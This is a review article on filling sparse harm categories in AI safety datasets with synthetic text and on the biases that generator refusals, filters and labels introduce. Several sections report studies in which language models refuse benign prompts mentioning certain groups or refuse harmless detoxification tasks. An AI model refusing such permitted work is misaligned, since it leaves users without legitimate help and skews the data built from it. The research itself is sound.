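# Filling sparse harm categories with synthetic data and the biases this introduces

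## Why some harm categories have few examples

Developers of chatbots and online platforms train filters and test their systems on safety datasets, which are collections of text sorted by the kind of harm it could do. Each kind, such as self-harm, threats or fraud, is a harm category. Some categories have thousands of real examples, meaning texts that people wrote for their own purposes and that someone later collected and labelled. Others have a few dozen or none. A category is sparse if it has too few real examples to train a filter or to measure a system's performance precisely.

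A common remedy is to have a language model write the missing texts. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe a safety filter from the chip company NVIDIA. They use synthetic examples for categories that are scarce, legally restricted, or unsafe for annotators to write themselves. This is quick, but synthetic examples can differ from real ones, and the difference then affects any filter trained on them and any score computed from them. How much this matters depends partly on why the real examples were missing, since a team that may not legally hold the material has very few alternatives, unlike a team that lacks labelling hours.

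### Guard models and the two uses of a category

The filter is a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. The NVIDIA model takes a user's prompt, an optional image and a chatbot's response, and returns a safe or unsafe label and, on request, a list of the categories violated. Singh and colleagues adapted these categories from an earlier dataset, AEGIS 2.0, which has thirteen core categories and a set of finer ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the taxonomy behind OpenAI's moderation system of the time: five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, one of which is hateful content that threatens or calls for violence.

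Developers use the labelled examples in a category to train a guard model and to test it. In training, the examples teach the model what the category looks like, but a small set can also teach it accidental patterns. Markov and colleagues found that their model flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. In testing, developers measure the finished model's recall, or detection rate, which is the share of harmful examples it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless examples it flags. They need both measures because a model that flags everything has perfect recall.

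### What twenty prompts can establish

Take a constructed case: a threats category with 20 real prompts, of which a guard model catches 15. Its measured recall is 75%. Another 20 prompts from the same source would probably have given a different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different. The Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, contains every true recall value that lies within z standard errors of the observed one. For an observed share p̂ in n examples its limits are

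$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.75, n = 20 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is about 53% to 89%, so the data are compatible with a guard model that misses anywhere from about 11% to 47% of threats. If the model had caught 150 of 200 prompts, the interval would be 69% to 80%.

This scatter from sample to sample is variance. For a share, it equals p(1 − p)/n, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points here and shrinks as n grows. A larger sample does not reduce bias. Suppose half of all real threats are explicit and half are veiled, and the guard model catches 90% of the explicit ones and 50% of the veiled ones. Its true recall is 70%. A team that gathers threats by searching for violent words will find mostly explicit ones and measure a recall near 90%, whether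 it gathers 20 or 20,000.

True recall is defined only for a particular target distribution, which is the mix of real cases that the developer wants the score to describe. In the example, that mix is the threats that users of one product send, in the proportions they send them. The same guard model could have a different recall on a gaming forum. Markov and colleagues found a difference between distributions in their own data, where prompts from production traffic were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets.

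The expected squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias. Adding synthetic examples to the 20 prompts reduces the variance and may add bias. If the bias exceeds about 10 points, even an unlimited number of synthetic examples gives a larger expected squared error than the 20 real prompts alone.

### Low prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real traffic that falls in a category. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. These figures are old and rough, and a random sample elsewhere in the same paper shows 0.09% and 0.03%, about twice as much. At 0.017%, a team that samples at random must read about 118,000 prompts to find the 20 threats of the constructed example. Commercial moderators typically take 10 to 30 seconds per decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health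 and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). At that pace the search takes between 330 and 980 hours, and the 20 threats give an interval 36 points wide.

More recent numbers are of the same order. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The definitions and the product differ from those of 2023, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.05% is still a great many messages, but the reading time needed to find and label them is scarce.

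Automatic screening is of limited help with rare categories because false positives can outnumber real examples. If 0.017% of prompts are threats, a million prompts contain 170, and a guard model with 75% recall catches about 128 of them. If its false-positive rate is only 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless prompts, so nearly nine flags in ten are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of calculation for the image-sharing platform Pinterest, in which a false-positive rate of 0.1% at a prevalence of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. User reports do not solve the problem either. Many harms go unreported, some users do not report content they were looking for, and at Pinterest prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

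One response is to supplement measurements of ordinary traffic with test conversations selected because they are likely to go wrong. OpenAI does this, and cautions that error rates on these conversations do not represent average use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports gains on suicide, self-harm and harm to others in conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations. Such tests can show whether one model version improves on another in hard cases, but they don't measure how often the model fails in actual use.

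### Legal limits

Collecting some harmful material is illegal, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out that it is illegal in most countries, that most organizations have no access to it, and that no standard evaluation dataset exists. They add that the usual substitute, prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a model to expose its failures), may not reflect how offenders behave.

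For images, developers cannot legally generate synthetic examples either. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making or possessing AI-generated abuse images is a crime in Britain. Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested whether a model could produce such images. The 2026 Act lets the minister permit particular organizations to hold abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing, but this does not help developers without that permission. Some US states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, those exemptions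 do not protect against stricter federal law.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against six of the seven harm categories in a Canadian bill. It left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, so that category has no score. Written requests are easier to hold than images, however. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, includes 25 prompts on child sexual exploitation, as many as in any of its other categories. A category can therefore have many requests but no examples of the requested material.

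Privacy law has a milder effect, mainly on researchers outside the companies that hold the data. Markov and colleagues could not release their test set of production traffic "for privacy and legal reasons", and published results on public data instead. An academic group may therefore have no examples in a category where a large company has some.

### Harm to annotators

People have to read harmful examples to label them, and this work can be distressing. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 content moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderating staff, and 24.4% reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored between four and five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often, and reported more secondary trauma. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it cannot establish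 whether the exposure or the distress came first, and people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing. Still, two earlier surveys found the same pattern, and the high response rate makes it less likely that only the worst affected answered.

Asking staff to write harmful text has its own problems. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers carry an extra burden because they play the malicious user rather than observe one. They argue largely by analogy with actors, soldiers and participants in virtual-reality experiments, and acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the work. A red-teamer interviewed in *Organization Matters* (2025) called labelling harmful content "mentally exhausting" and said its purpose was to supply training data for automated labelling tools.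 Text that staff write on request is also not a real example, since nobody wrote it for their own purposes, so it can fill a category without matching the target distribution.

### Taxonomies with nearly empty cells

Some scarcity arises because taxonomies divide the same examples among many subcategories. In the random sample of Markov and colleagues, 0.17% of texts were hateful, and only 0.03% were in the subcategory of hateful threats. CatQA, a taxonomy that *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses, has 11 categories with five subcategories each. A dataset of 200 prompts spread evenly over those 55 subcategories would have fewer than four in each.

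Real prompts are spread unevenly across harm categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses 200 prompts in 14 categories. A balanced core has 10 per category, mostly from a benchmark of unsafe requests, and the other 60 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Of these 60, 44 fell into three categories (hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation), while seven categories, including elections, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, got none. The imbalance would probably have been greater without caps on category size. The seven categories that gained no real prompts have only 10 each, so one changed verdict moves a category's score by 10 points.

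Merging subcategories would put more examples in each category, but Markov and colleagues defend keeping them separate because a call to kill the members of a group has different consequences from a claim that they are dishonest, and because finer definitions reduce disagreement between annotators. Examples borrowed from other datasets have to be relabeled because, as Singh and colleagues note, the field has no standard set of categories. For example, self-harm is a top-level category at OpenAI but a subcategory of physical harm in CatQA, and CatQA puts hate, harassment and violence under one heading that OpenAI divides into three.

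### Active learning as the main alternative

A team with access to production traffic can use active learning to find more real examples before generating synthetic ones. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which unlabelled texts people should label next. Markov and colleagues drew a large random batch of production data, masked personal information and scored the texts with their latest model. They selected some texts at random, some that scored above a threshold for at least one category, and some that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They reweighted the selection to keep it varied, had it labelled, retrained the model and repeated the cycle.

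They compared this with random sampling over three rounds, labelling about 2,000 texts per round under each method. About 40% of the actively chosen texts were undesired in some way, versus 3.4% of the random ones. Active selection raised the share of every category at least tenfold. The largest gain was 22-fold, for hateful threats, which rose from 0.03% to 0.67% of texts. A gain of that size would cut the 118,000 prompts in the constructed example to about 5,300. However, the 22-fold figure is also the least certain, because 0.03% of some 6,000 texts is about two examples. The 17-fold gain for sexual content is more reliable because random sampling found roughly 90 examples.

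The number of examples in a harm category depends on how posts are selected. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) grouped similar Reddit posts into clusters and took the posts with the most uncertain labels from each cluster. The resulting 600 training texts included 30 about emergencies, compared with 12 under random selection and none under another established method, which looks for a representative subset. Five of every six texts were a language model's variations on a labelled post, so the 30 and 12 texts correspond to roughly five and two real posts.

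Actively chosen examples suit training better than measurement. A team that labels mainly what its classifier already suspects will collect the threats the classifier can recognize, and recall measured on them will be too high. Dobi and colleagues avoid this bias by giving every item a known chance of selection. An item's chance rises with its views and its risk score but never reaches zero, and the estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its probability of being drawn. Violations that the risk score misses therefore still count, with large weights. Unequal weights increase the estimate's variance, which Dobi and colleagues track through the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of 20 prompts has ten times the weight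 of each of the others, the effective sample size is about seven.

All of this requires existing traffic to search, so a new product or an outside researcher cannot begin this way. It also leaves the legal limits in place and concentrates the harm to annotators, because a larger share of what they read is undesired. In the OpenAI experiment, that share rose about twelvefold. Even with OpenAI's production data, Markov and colleagues found very few undesired examples in some subcategories after several rounds. They used the language model GPT-3 to write examples for those subcategories and for the first version of the classifier.

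## How a language model is made to write the missing examples

OpenAI used GPT-3 to write examples in a few steps, which later pipelines mostly follow. A team defines the category and gathers seed material, which may be real texts or lists of attributes to vary. It builds a prompt from these and sends it to the generator, the language model that writes the synthetic examples. A model may then rewrite the draft. Finally, a person, another model or a simple rule labels the text, and the team adds it to the dataset.

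Write π(c) for how often the pipeline uses prompt c, G(x | c) for the probability that the generator answers with text x (counting any rewrite), and a(x) for the probability that later checks keep x. The synthetic examples then follow the distribution

$$q(x) \propto a(x)\sum_c \pi(c)\,G(x\mid c)$$

The developer chooses the prompts and the checks but usually inherits G from whoever trained the generator. The target distribution does not appear in the formula, so real usage affects q only if real texts enter the prompts or guide the checks. If no prompt leads the generator to write a particular kind of threat, generating more texts from the same prompts will not add it.

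### What the output depends on at each step

In the constructed example of the threats category with 20 real prompts, the definition might ask for threats of violence against a person. A generator given only that sentence will tend to write explicit threats, the most typical case, so the dataset will have too few veiled threats unless the definition describes them.

Most of the information about how real people write threats comes from the seeds, and 20 seeds provide little of it. A kind of threat that makes up 5% of the target distribution has a 36% chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) of not appearing among 20 randomly drawn seeds, and nothing in the later steps shows that it is missing.

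The draft depends on the definition, the seeds, any instructions about length or format, and the generator's training, which may include training to refuse such requests. A rewrite depends mainly on the draft. It can change the wording, tone or language, but it seldom introduces a new kind of threat. It can also change the meaning enough that the text no longer belongs in the category.

An annotator may read each generated text and label it by its content, or the pipeline may label every text it requested as a threat "threats", whatever the generator wrote. Finally, the team decides how many texts to add, so the frequency of threats in the dataset is a design choice and does not reflect how common they are in traffic.

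### Templates with randomly filled slots

Markov and colleagues could find hardly any public data on self-harm to use as seeds for the first version of their classifier. They wrote a zero-shot prompt, which contains instructions but no examples, with slots that a program filled at random. The slots covered the form of self-harm, the narrator's point of view, age and gender, the time of the event, the type of text and the quality of the writing. Another slot held an arbitrary everyday word that the text had to include, which pushes the generator away from its most likely output. A fixed instruction banned the name of the category so that a classifier could not learn to rely on it. The team then labelled the results.

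Seven slots with ten values each would give ten million different prompts, but the template varies them only in the seven ways its writer thought of. The generator's defaults determine everything else. Filling each slot independently at random also ignores how attributes go together in real life. If "teenager", "formal letter" and "forum post" are all on the lists, teenagers will write about as many formal letters as forum posts. Persona prompting, in which the generator writes as a described character, extends the narrator slots and has the same limitation.

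Markov and colleagues also used templates to break a false association in earlier versions of their classifier, which had flagged the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote sentences that attach a negative trait to a subject, then filled the subject slot either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds on which 1 is perfect, from 0.417 to 0.551. They argue that because neither the group nor the trait predicts the label alone, the model has to learn the combination. Sentences that call a blanket selfish don't resemble real traffic, so synthetic examples can evidently help in training without being realistic, though unrealistic examples would be a poor basis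 for measuring recall.

### Real examples as seeds

Markov and colleagues switched to few-shot prompting for the subcategories that active learning had left nearly empty. This method puts existing examples in the prompt and asks the model for more like them. They had the output labelled and inspected it by hand, because a model can exaggerate biases in the examples it is given. They report a "nontrivial" improvement but give no figure.

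Few-shot output resembles the seeds in topic, length and tone, even where those features are accidental. If all the threats in a prompt concern former partners, most of the new ones probably will too. Drawing a different handful of seeds for each prompt reduces this, but 20 seeds are few to draw from.

Paraphrasing ties each output more closely to a single text. Hassan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write five variations of each Reddit post that preserved its label, then gave each variation the label a person had assigned to the original. Applied to the 20 threats, this method would yield 120 texts, including the originals, with the same proportions of each kind of threat and the same kinds missing.

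Even a close variation of an example can fit the original's label poorly. In Hassan and colleagues' dataset, a post about where to get nerve-agent antidote pens is labeled "emergency", a category they define as non-medical. One of its variations, about how to get an EpiPen for severe allergies, kept that label even though it fits their medical-advice category at least as well.

### Controlling the distance from the seed

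A paraphrase needs to differ from its seed to add much, but if it differs a lot it may no longer belong to the category. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) tried to control how far paraphrases move from their seeds in two stages. Both stages use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that similar ones lie close together.

In the first stage they took an existing text x, added up the embeddings of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and placed the resulting vector t in front of a written prompt naming the class. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the original text from this input, with the loss

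$$\mathcal L = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\sum_i w_i\,\lVert t-e_i\rVert,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert t-e_i\rVert)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert t-e_j\rVert)}$$

where e_i is the embedding of the i-th output token and α is 3. The first term rewards reproducing the text. The second penalizes distance from the target vector and gives most weight to the nearest tokens. Since a sum does not record word order, the model cannot recover the original exactly and writes something similar, and this inexactness is where the new text comes from. (Activation steering, a related technique, changes a model's internal state rather than its input.)

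Each vector that Rad and colleagues used for augmentation came from a text already in the dataset, so the new texts cluster around the old ones, and regions with no seed texts stay empty. They nonetheless present the vectors as a way to cover a wide range of meanings.

In the second stage, another model, Mixtral, rewrites each text. The pipeline accepts a rewrite only if its embedding differs enough from the seed's. A judge model must also confirm that the label still holds and that the rewrite applies at least one of the requested transformations. The pipeline returns rejected drafts to Mixtral with the judge's reasons.

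For the test, Rad and colleagues sorted the malicious prompts of two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard, into four classes and trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa. They started with 600 existing examples per class, then added 600 from the first stage, and then 1,200 from the second. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), averaged over classes. The last column uses a random sample of Mixtral's raw output instead of the accepted rewrites.

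| Classifier and dataset | Original examples | With first stage | With accepted rewrites | With unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The last two columns use equal numbers of texts, so the difference between them is the value of the checks, one to five points. In the first row, the unchecked rewrites undid part of the first stage's gain. The evidence for steering by vectors is weaker, because the first stage doubled the training set and Rad and colleagues did not compare it with 600 examples generated without the vector. ModernBERT's F1 on controversial topics in WildGuard also fell from 0.76 to 0.70, a loss the averages do not show. The experiments used an ample 600 seeds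 per class, so a team with 20 cannot tell from them what to expect.

### Generation from a written policy

A team with no seed examples can generate training data from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to train filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted content. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described training on data generated from such a list as the method's novel part.

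Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to avoid harm, to write queries across the listed categories. The model then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query, and another model removed refusals. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining texts and by rewriting them with known jailbreaking techniques, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. Outside contractors supplied more harmless queries.

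When the policy changes, the team can quickly update the training data by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for anyone to send the newly restricted requests. The drawback is that the first drafts depend only on the list and the generator, so they will omit harms that the list does not describe and phrasings to which the generator assigns low probability.

### HaloGuard 1.0

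*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, applies policy-driven generation to a general guard model for user prompts. Its constitution has 46 policies, of which 29 cover harms such as fraud and self-harm and 17 cover ordinary uses such as programming and cooking. The policies are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The harm policies account for 2,416 subcategories, and some of these describe legitimate requests that are close to the harm.

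The language model generates prompts for one subcategory at a time. The entry for one subcategory, the choice of flammable materials for arson, lists words that such requests share with innocent ones, such as "accelerant", and the innocent uses that a guard model is most likely to confuse with them, such as forensic fire investigation. It also lists three ways of asking, three levels of detail and three formats, which combine into 27 kinds of prompt. The subcategories are this narrow because the model keeps returning to a few typical cases when given a broad instruction. Narrow instructions make the prompts more varied, but only across harms that the writers of the constitution foresaw.

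According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts commonly look "too clean", meaning grammatically uniform, overly explicit and unlike real traffic. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognize signs that a prompt was generated instead of learning the policy. To counter this, the paper's pipeline retrieves an existing prompt on a related topic and has the generator imitate its length, tone and vocabulary. Generated texts tended to be about one length band longer than requested, so the team adjusted its targets to compensate. A further rewrite makes some prompts sound more human.

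The existing prompts, called anchors, are a mixture of real and benchmark-derived text. The team drew them, along with difficult harmless cases, from about 161,000 records listed in the report. Only about 10,700 of these records come from WildChat and ToxicChat, two collections of users' conversations with chatbots. Most of the others come from safety datasets, jailbreak collections and test prompts, which may also include some real prompts. Imitating the anchors makes the output less uniform, but it may also make the output read more like safety benchmarks than like ordinary users' prompts.

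*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no comparison with a guard model trained on unstyled prompts, so the effect of the remedy is unknown. The smaller of its two models averages an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best rival tested, but it also differs from the rivals in base model, policy, harmless examples and much else. The anchors also include training data from four of the seven benchmarks. The scores are only partly consistent with an advantage from familiar style. The larger model's biggest leads over the best rival, 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuard, are on two of these four benchmarks. But it also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not among the listed sources, and trails on the first Aegis benchmark, which is. The overlap also weakens a multilingual test that the report calls out-of-distribution, because the test's prompts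 derive largely from WildGuard's data, the largest source on the list.

The pipeline's other main technique is to pair every harmful subcategory with a harmless twin. The twin keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but gives the user a legitimate purpose, chosen from nine types such as legal, historical or journalistic. If every training prompt containing "malware" were harmful, a guard model could score well by flagging the word, and it would then block security staff. OpenAI used the same reasoning for its blanket sentences, and the pipeline extends it to the whole taxonomy. When the generator writes a harmful prompt and its twin in a single call, both imitate the same anchor, so a guard model can't use style to infer the label. This works even if the anchors don't resemble real traffic, because the two prompts only need to resemble each other.

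The twins may still differ in more than purpose. The instructions for each twin name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, and a search-based check corrected errors in about 3% of these citations. If the harmless prompts include such references more often than the harmful ones do, a guard model could learn to treat citing a statute as a sign of innocence, even though a malicious user can cite one too.

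The team added versions disguised with techniques such as role-play and encoded text, along with translations into 46 languages, bringing the total to about 1.26 million prompts. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harm, and 17% are ordinary. The team chose this mix to balance missed harms against false alarms, so these proportions don't reflect how often any harm occurs.

### Filling particular gaps around real data

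Generation can also supplement a mostly human dataset. For the NVIDIA filter, Singh and colleagues use it mainly for refusals and jailbreak patterns, in an eight-stage pipeline that runs from seed collection to labelling. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation published with the filter, reports that the human-annotated data rarely contained conversations in which a harmless prompt receives an unsafe response. To obtain responses, the company used several general language models and a small one that it had trained to answer unsafely. The unsafe response in such a conversation therefore depends on what the small model learned from that training.

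In the human-annotated image training data, 99% of the images are real photographs or text on a plain background. In one annotation project, a pipeline used category descriptions to generate prompts and captions of suitable images, and annotators searched approved libraries for matching pictures. Singh and colleagues expected this to be the most efficient method, but it was 25 to 30% slower than giving annotators real images and asking them to write the prompts. The captions described plausible scenes, but annotators often could not find pictures of them in the libraries.

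People labelled much of this material, but language models labelled some of the synthetic part. Two of the three judge models NVIDIA names, Qwen 235B and Gemma-3-27B, also wrote some of the responses. If a model is wrong about what an unsafe response looks like, it may write examples with that error and then, as judge, confirm that they are correct.

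## How refusals, filters and labels change what a category contains

Generators do not answer every prompt, and developers do not keep every answer. Both steps can favour some kinds of text over others. Let g(x) be the density of text x among the drafts of a generator that never refused, r(x) the chance that the actual generator refuses instead of writing x, and f(x) the chance that x passes the filter. The final set then has the density

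$$q(x) \propto g(x)\,[1-r(x)]\,f(x)$$

This is the earlier formula for synthetic examples with refusal written out separately. Generators refuse prompts, not texts, so r(x) is an average over the prompts that could have led to x. Refusals and filters change the dataset's mix only if their rates differ between texts. A filter that discards nine in ten drafts of every kind leaves the mix unchanged, although it takes ten times as many drafts to produce a dataset of the same size.

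Suppose a generator refuses no requests and writes 500 explicit threats and 500 veiled ones, for instance in coded language. A filter keeps 90% of the explicit threats and 30% of the veiled ones, or 450 and 150, so 75% of the kept set is explicit. A guard model that catches 95% of explicit threats and 55% of veiled ones has a recall of 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85% on this set, but only 75% on an even mix of real threats. Checking the kept texts one by one would not reveal this ten-point overestimate, because every text is a threat with the right label.

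Refusals can increase this error or offset it. If the generator also refused 40% of the requests for explicit threats, 270 explicit and 150 veiled ones would remain. The measured recall would be 81%, and the error would be smaller only because the two distortions happen to have opposite effects.

### Which requests generators refuse

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether refusal depends on which group a harmful request targets. They turned 800 existing requests into templates and inserted 41 groups, so that versions of a request differed only in the group. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and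 the French were among the least refused. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, while gender made no significant difference for GPT-4o. When a request combined a highly refused group with a rarely refused one, the refusal rate was usually close to the highly refused group's rate.

When models refuse to write hateful text about some groups more than others, a hate category filled with their output will have the fewest examples about the groups they refuse most, which are often historically marginalized. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a large dataset generated with eight models. Each model received the same 155,380 prompts, which asked for a fictional character's positive or negative views about one of 34 identity groups. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable text for 99.2% of the prompts, Claude 3 Haiku for only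 12.3%, and the other six models fell in between. Across all eight models, 36,560 prompts per group yielded 25,961 texts about men but only 20,461 about Jews. Half the prompts asked for positive views, which models have less reason to refuse, so the gap is probably wider among the negative ones.

Differences in refusal rates also affect which models write most of the texts in the category. The three commercial models in *PersonaHate* received three-eighths of the prompts but wrote only about 5% of the texts labeled hateful. They refused more often, and few of the texts they did write were labeled hateful. A guard model trained on this category therefore learns mostly from hate speech written by small open models.

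Pipelines that rewrite real texts face refusals too. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from real posts while preserving their meaning. Depending on the model and dataset, the models refused or added moral commentary in 3% to 32% of cases, mostly for the more toxic posts. The share of refusals involving posts about nationality was 1.63 times those posts' share of the data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender, so a model was roughly twice as likely to refuse a post about nationality as one about gender. Models might refuse more often if asked to paraphrase the same posts with their toxicity intact, since detoxification is a harmless task. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which proposes another way to generate toxic training data,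 reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or unable to write explicitly toxic text even under prompts designed to elicit it.

Refusals can also remove harmless examples. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jews and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. A guard model trained on data that lacks such texts has fewer chances to learn that mentioning a group is not hateful. Protection was weaker for disability. One model, Airavata, gave unsafe answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the audit.

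Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal patterns changed little between generations of the Llama and Qwen families. If this holds generally, a newer model from the same family will leave similar gaps. However, they compared few generations, and the difference between families was not statistically significant. All these studies used generators from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

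### What a classifier filter removes

A common filter is a classifier trained on real examples, which discards a draft if it predicts a label other than the intended one. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) examined this filter's effect on paraphrases of 30,132 social-media posts, 26% of which human annotators had labelled hateful. Three open models (Llama 2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) paraphrased the posts, and each paraphrase kept its original's label. After removing near-copies and malformed output, the researchers trained classifiers either on all the remaining paraphrases or only on those that passed the filter.

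The filter discarded about a quarter of the paraphrases but around nine in ten of those labelled hateful, so the hateful share fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%. The table gives the macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes) of the largest classifier trained, and the ranges cover the three generators. The test sets are held-out posts from the original source, Twitter posts on other topics, and HateCheck, 3,727 sentences designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers.

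| Training data | Hateful share | Original source | Other Twitter topics | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 26% | .811 | .507 | .386 |
| All paraphrases | 26% | .754–.772 | .675–.687 | .603–.665 |
| Filtered paraphrases | 2–4% | .802–.808 | .525–.539 | .346–.371 |
| Real posts and all paraphrases | 26% | .809–.812 | .583–.593 | .558–.619 |

Training on the filtered paraphrases gave nearly the same scores as training on the real posts, as the selection formula would suggest. The filter was trained on the real posts and passed only texts whose intended label it already predicted, so the surviving set contained little that could correct its mistakes. Without the filter, the classifiers lost four to six points on the original source and gained far more on unfamiliar text. Mixing the unfiltered paraphrases with the real posts kept much of that gain with almost no loss on the original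 source. Two smaller classifiers showed the same pattern.

The loss of unusual wording may explain only part of the difference, however, because filtering also made the training set smaller and removed nearly all its hateful examples. A classifier trained on few hateful examples will rarely flag hate. Casula and colleagues did not test a filtered set with the hateful share restored to 26%, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

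The filter was not usually wrong about individual texts. Two expert annotators labelled 3,000 of the paraphrases by hand, half of them derived from hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 had changed label, mostly from hateful to harmless, which implies that between half and nearly all of the paraphrases of hateful posts were no longer hateful. The unfiltered training set therefore contained many wrong labels, yet classifiers trained on it scored better on unfamiliar text than those trained on the filtered set. Casula and colleagues suggest that this was because the paraphrases had a more varied vocabulary or because they led the classifiers to learn different shortcuts.

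There is some evidence that classifiers could learn different shortcuts from synthetic text than from real posts. In the real posts, slurs and swear words were among the words most typical of the hateful class. In Mixtral's paraphrases, words such as "woman", "homosexual" and "individuals" had replaced the slurs at the top of the list. A classifier trained on these paraphrases might treat ordinary names for groups as signs of hate, even if its average score is higher.

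More than a third of the paraphrased texts also no longer mentioned the identity group in the original. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell heavily, and mentions of religion and disability fell less. Over half the posts about several kinds of identity, such as race and gender, kept only one or none. A category filled this way would have few examples of hate against Black women, even if the seeds had many. Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, but Mistral and Mixtral, which have no official moderation mechanism, softened the posts in much the same way as Llama 2. Choosing a generator that seldom refuses may therefore not prevent these changes.

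Some of the output was recognizably artificial. Between 5% and 14% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, were refusals or descriptions of the post. In a separate sample of 500 texts, three-quarters of them synthetic, the annotators identified the source correctly 88% of the time, while always answering "synthetic" would have scored 75%. One giveaway was misplaced politeness, such as a crude demand reworded as "kindly halt this conduct". Annotators distinguished the texts in *PersonaHate* from human posts only 59% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. Those texts may have been harder to recognize because of newer models and character descriptions, or because the annotators were less practised.

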